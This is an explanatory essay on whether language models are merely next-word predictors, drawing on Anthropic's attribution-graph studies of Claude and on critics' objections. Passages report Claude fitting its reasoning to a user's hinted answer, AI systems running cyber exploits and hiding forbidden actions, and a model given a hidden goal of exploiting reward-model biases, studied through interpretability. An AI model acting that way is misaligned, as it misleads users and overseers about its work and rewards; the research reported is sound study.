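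The Mythos finding is about what the model can do, not how it does it. When a model answers a hard problem without writing any steps, the work must happen within its forward passes. It could be a chain of steps like the one from webs to spiders to legs, a shortcut like the one from Dallas to Austin, or a mixture of the two. To find out which, researchers still have to trace the model's computation on the individual problem and intervene in it.

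## Which caveats and objections limit the argument?

Lindsey's experiments refute the claim that a language model never looks beyond the next word, but they don't show how often one does. His team published cases in which its method worked, and the method doesn't work well on most prompts. Skeptics' objections are often about what words like "prediction" and "thinking" should mean, so more experiments on Claude may not settle them.

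### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They admit this is hard to measure, and "satisfying" is their own judgment. The cases they highlight are all successes, and even in these they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The figure is the share of prompts on which the graphs worked, not the share on which Claude did something clever. On the other three quarters, Claude may have relied on simple associations or on something too complicated for the graphs to show, and we can't tell which from the failures.

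This is why Lindsey and colleagues offer their cases as existence proofs. One well-tested counterexample, such as the carrot couplet, is enough to refute the claim that models never plan. Showing that models usually plan would require a sample of what people really ask and a method that works on nearly all of it. Lindsey and colleagues call their own examples a biased sample.

A few clear cases are enough to reject the claim that a model "just predicts the next token", because "just" implies that nothing else of interest is going on. But someone who hears Lindsey say that models think ahead will probably take him to mean that they normally do, and the evidence for that is weaker. The team found planned words in only about half of its poems, and rhyming is a task that rewards planning.

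The graphs also contain many circuits that the team calls "boring." In an addition problem, for example, many features only register that the text is about numbers or make the model more likely to output a number of some kind. The team concentrates on the other circuits, but a skeptic could reasonably suspect that the boring ones contribute more to a typical word than anything like a plan does.

A model can also use shallow and elaborate paths at the same time. When the team asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one path led from Jordan to basketball, and another led from the word "sport" to sports in general. Both made "basketball" more likely. The team found several paths for almost every prompt, including the Dallas question. Finding a shallow path in Claude therefore doesn't refute Lindsey's argument, but he hasn't shown that the shallow paths are unimportant.

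### What the graphs leave out

The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original, since it matches the original's output about half the time. One reader in a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's announcement compared this to tossing a coin, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so guessing would almost never match. The team corrects for the difference between the two models on each prompt, but it can't interpret the correction, so that part of the computation stays unexplained.

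Researchers may not need a copy of the model. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. He blames flaws in the architecture of one well-known image model, and reports that with ordinary improvements at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. He thinks most neurons in far larger models are understandable too, though he calls all this a working hypothesis. If he is right, Anthropic could look for "rabbit" directly in Claude's neurons, and Lindsey's remark about neurons lighting up could be literally true.

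A more serious gap is that the graphs take Claude's attention patterns as given, so they show how Claude used information from earlier tokens but not why it attended to those tokens.

In one of the team's own cases, the graph shows that Claude used a hint to work backwards, but it can't show why Claude used the hint. The researchers gave Claude a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's written reasoning arrived at those instead.

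This case supports Lindsey's argument in one way, because Claude chose a number to suit a later step. But it also shows that looking ahead doesn't make a model reliable. *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) has since explained part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku directs its attention.

### Why the team changed its priorities

Until recently, the team mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these produce behavior. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help AI safety now or within 6 to 18 months.

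Lindsey gives several reasons. Developers need to understand misbehavior, catch it during training and use, and foresee how training will shape a model. Models are also doing more reasoning that they don't write out. Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigating such incidents often requires working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

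This is a change of priorities, not a retraction. The team still does basic science on how models think and generalize, and in October Ayonrinde and Lindsey published their improved Jacobian lens. That tool and the new safety work would make little sense if Lindsey no longer believed that models take unspoken steps.

The move probably delays the complete account that could show how common planning is. Google DeepMind's team made a similar choice a year earlier, which Nanda and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a pivot from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well.

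### Are models "fundamentally" autocomplete?

In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson from their online course, Bergstrom and West argue that language models are fundamentally autocomplete systems like the one on a phone, only vastly more powerful. They write that when someone asks a question, the model tries to guess what would have come next if the question had been in its training data. As an example, they ask the reader to fill in the blank in a sentence about where a horse and a cow return home to. Most people say "barn", and so does ChatGPT.

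They are describing language models in general, not answering Lindsey. The ChatGPT sessions they show date from January 2025, two months before his paper. They also accept that a pure text predictor would be worse at conversation, and credit the improvement to later training from human feedback.

Much of this is compatible with Lindsey's view. He agrees with them about the output, and Claude's odd way of adding 36 and 59 supports their remark that models don't reason the way people do. His view conflicts with their warning against thinking that models are capable of logical reasoning. The barn example doesn't show that models lack this ability, because a person can get to "barn" by knowing where farm animals sleep, and we can't tell from the answer alone how ChatGPT got there. Claude went from Dallas to Texas to Austin while completing a sentence, which is a small piece of reasoning.

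Bergstrom and West also say that models lack a fundamental sense of truth and falsehood. Lindsey's own paper has evidence for and against this. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. So Claude keeps some track of what it knows. But if it recognizes a name and knows nothing else about the person, it can make something up. When the team gave Claude the cosine problem without a hint, it produced a number anyway. The researchers saw no evidence of a real calculation, though they couldn't rule one out. That answer fits Bergstrom and West's description of what models generate as "plausible dialogue".

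The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call language models "stochastic parrots", which suggests that the models string words together by probability without understanding them. Finding "Texas" inside Claude doesn't settle whether this is true, because someone could accept the two-step route and still deny that Claude understands what Texas is. However, the successful swap of Texas for California is evidence against the claim that Claude only repeats whole phrases.

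### Is planning just more prediction?

Some people accept the experiments but say that planning a rhyme is still prediction. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper who led Anthropic's interpretability research, responded to this objection in the Hacker News thread. He distinguished how a model generates text from what its training rewards. Fine-tuning changes what is rewarded, but the model still generates one word at a time, which he thinks is what critics mostly have in mind. He answered that predicting the next word really well requires doing a lot more.

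He gave an example that is not in the paper but resembles Hanna and Ameisen's later test of "a" and "an". When asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude says "An astronomer", so it has to anticipate the vowel before it writes "An". Olah called this planning on a very small scale.

Pre-training can teach a network to prepare information well before using it. Later tokens draw on the network's activity at earlier ones, so when training improves the prediction of one word, it also adjusts the computation at the earlier tokens that contributed to it.

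A reader replied to Olah that activity correlated with "astronomer" just makes "an" more likely, and that the question had already fixed the answer. This fairly describes the mechanism, but it explains how the model looks ahead rather than offering an alternative explanation. Hanna and Ameisen's interventions on a Qwen model also showed that the link between such activity and "an" is more than a correlation. Whether looking one word ahead counts as planning is largely a matter of taste.

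A common mistake in this debate is to conclude that a system lacks an ability because a simpler, lower-level description of the system is also true. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy". A brain is a mass of firing neurons, yet it can do arithmetic. Someone who says that a model can't plan because it predicts tokens still needs to explain why predicting tokens rules out planning. Some skeptics do offer a reason, such as the fixed amount of computation a model can use for each token.

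Another Hacker News reader objected that "rabbit" in the couplet might be active only because the first line mentions a carrot, and that the line ending in "green" doesn't rhyme. The first point does little to weaken the argument, because what matters is that the word was active before the line began and changed what Claude wrote. A human poet might also think of a rabbit because of the carrot. The researchers put "green" there themselves, so they had no reason to expect a rhyme. The reader was right that one poem proves little, but the paper also reports the test on 25 poems.

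The same reader complained that the team had not ruled out "well-tuned-but-dumb next-token prediction". That phrase could mean a process with no representation of later words, in which case the effect of "rabbit" on the word "like" is evidence against it. It could also mean any process that ends in a probability for the next token. No experiment could count against that claim, and Lindsey already agrees that models work this way.

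### The words "thinking" and "planning"

Other readers objected mainly to the vocabulary. The announcement has "thoughts" in its title, and one reader complained that words like "thinking" and "mind" were scattered everywhere. Olah answered that the post was for a non-technical audience and that the two papers behind it run to about 150 dense pages. Someone else replied that the authors still had to defend the word "think". Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic sells Claude and so has a reason to overstate what it is.

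Olah explains the wording in his reply but doesn't defend it. "Claude planned to end on 'rabbit'" can be restated as "features for 'rabbit' were active before the line began, and suppressing them changed the words that followed". Lindsey's argument still works with this wording, because it depends only on the activity and its effects. The restatement removes the suggestion of intention or awareness, for which the experiments gave no evidence. The complaint is therefore a good criticism of Anthropic's publicity, but it does little to weaken Lindsey's argument.

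Work by outsiders best answers the worry about Anthropic's commercial interest. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replicated and extended the attribution-graph work in a collaboration that included Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Goodfire. Other groups have looked for planning in open models and found much less in some than in others.

Anthropic's choice of words causes confusion. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, writes that admirers and critics of the July 2026 workspace paper frequently took Anthropic to be saying that its models are conscious. Anthropic made the much weaker claim that some patterns in Claude's computations are analogous to one prominent model of conscious thought, but people are likely to miss the difference when a company uses a theory of consciousness to describe its product. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues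 for admitting that we don't know what these systems are. That seems wise on the question of consciousness, but it is less apt for the narrower question of whether "rabbit" was active at the line break, which researchers can test.

### Other arguments against the phrase

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay separates a model's training from its inner workings and cites an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts line breaks. A line break is a token, so predicting one is literally next-token prediction. Claude represents its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space and makes comparisons by rotating such shapes. Knowing the task would not have been enough to predict this mechanism.

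Alexander also says that the inside of a model probably looks like a world model, "the same as yours". Lindsey's experiments support a narrower claim, that Claude uses particular concepts on particular prompts. Claude's method of addition also differs from the one people learn at school.

Kelsey Piper argues from training and behavior, without looking inside the model. In her essay for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), she calls the next-word description "highbrow misinformation", meaning claims that are rarely false as worded but still mislead people. She asked GPT-2, an early model without post-training, who was president in 1880, and it continued the sentence with invented history. Modern assistants answer the question because developers further trained them to follow instructions and give answers people approve of. She concludes that almost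 all the intelligent behavior we see comes from this further training.

GPT-2 is a poor test of this, as Piper partly concedes, because it is also a very weak model. Larger pre-trained models do much more, and one of them already had the workspace that Gurnee and colleagues studied. A reader of Piper's essay went to the other extreme and insisted that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage and that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions.

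Piper also points out that an assistant can write deliberately surprising text on request, which she thinks a machine for producing the most likely word could not do. This argument is weaker than it looks, because surprising text is likely to follow a request for it.

Reinforcement learning is a better reason to be careful with the word "prediction", because it rewards whole answers and has no existing text to match. After this training, a probability of 80% for a token is more like the rate at which the model will choose that token than a forecast.

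However, we can't tell how the network computes just from knowing that its training signal is different. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had given the hidden goal of pleasing the scoring systems used in training by exploiting their known biases. The model had learned about these biases from invented documents, and fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, then taught it to act on some of them. One feature for the biases was active in all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as dialogues with an assistant, but in only one without that formatting. Fine-tuning had apparently linked the biases the model had read about to the assistant character.

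This feature and others like it also affected behavior that nobody had directly trained. After writing a poem, the model often added a verse about having written it. According to the documents, the scoring systems rated such verses highly. Suppressing the features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

The model's habit of recommending chocolate had a different origin, because the developers had trained this bias directly. When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for the biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Features that respond to recipes in general contributed more, by directly promoting the word. The same training had produced a general strategy in one case and something close to a memorized habit in the other, and the researchers could tell them apart only by looking inside the model.
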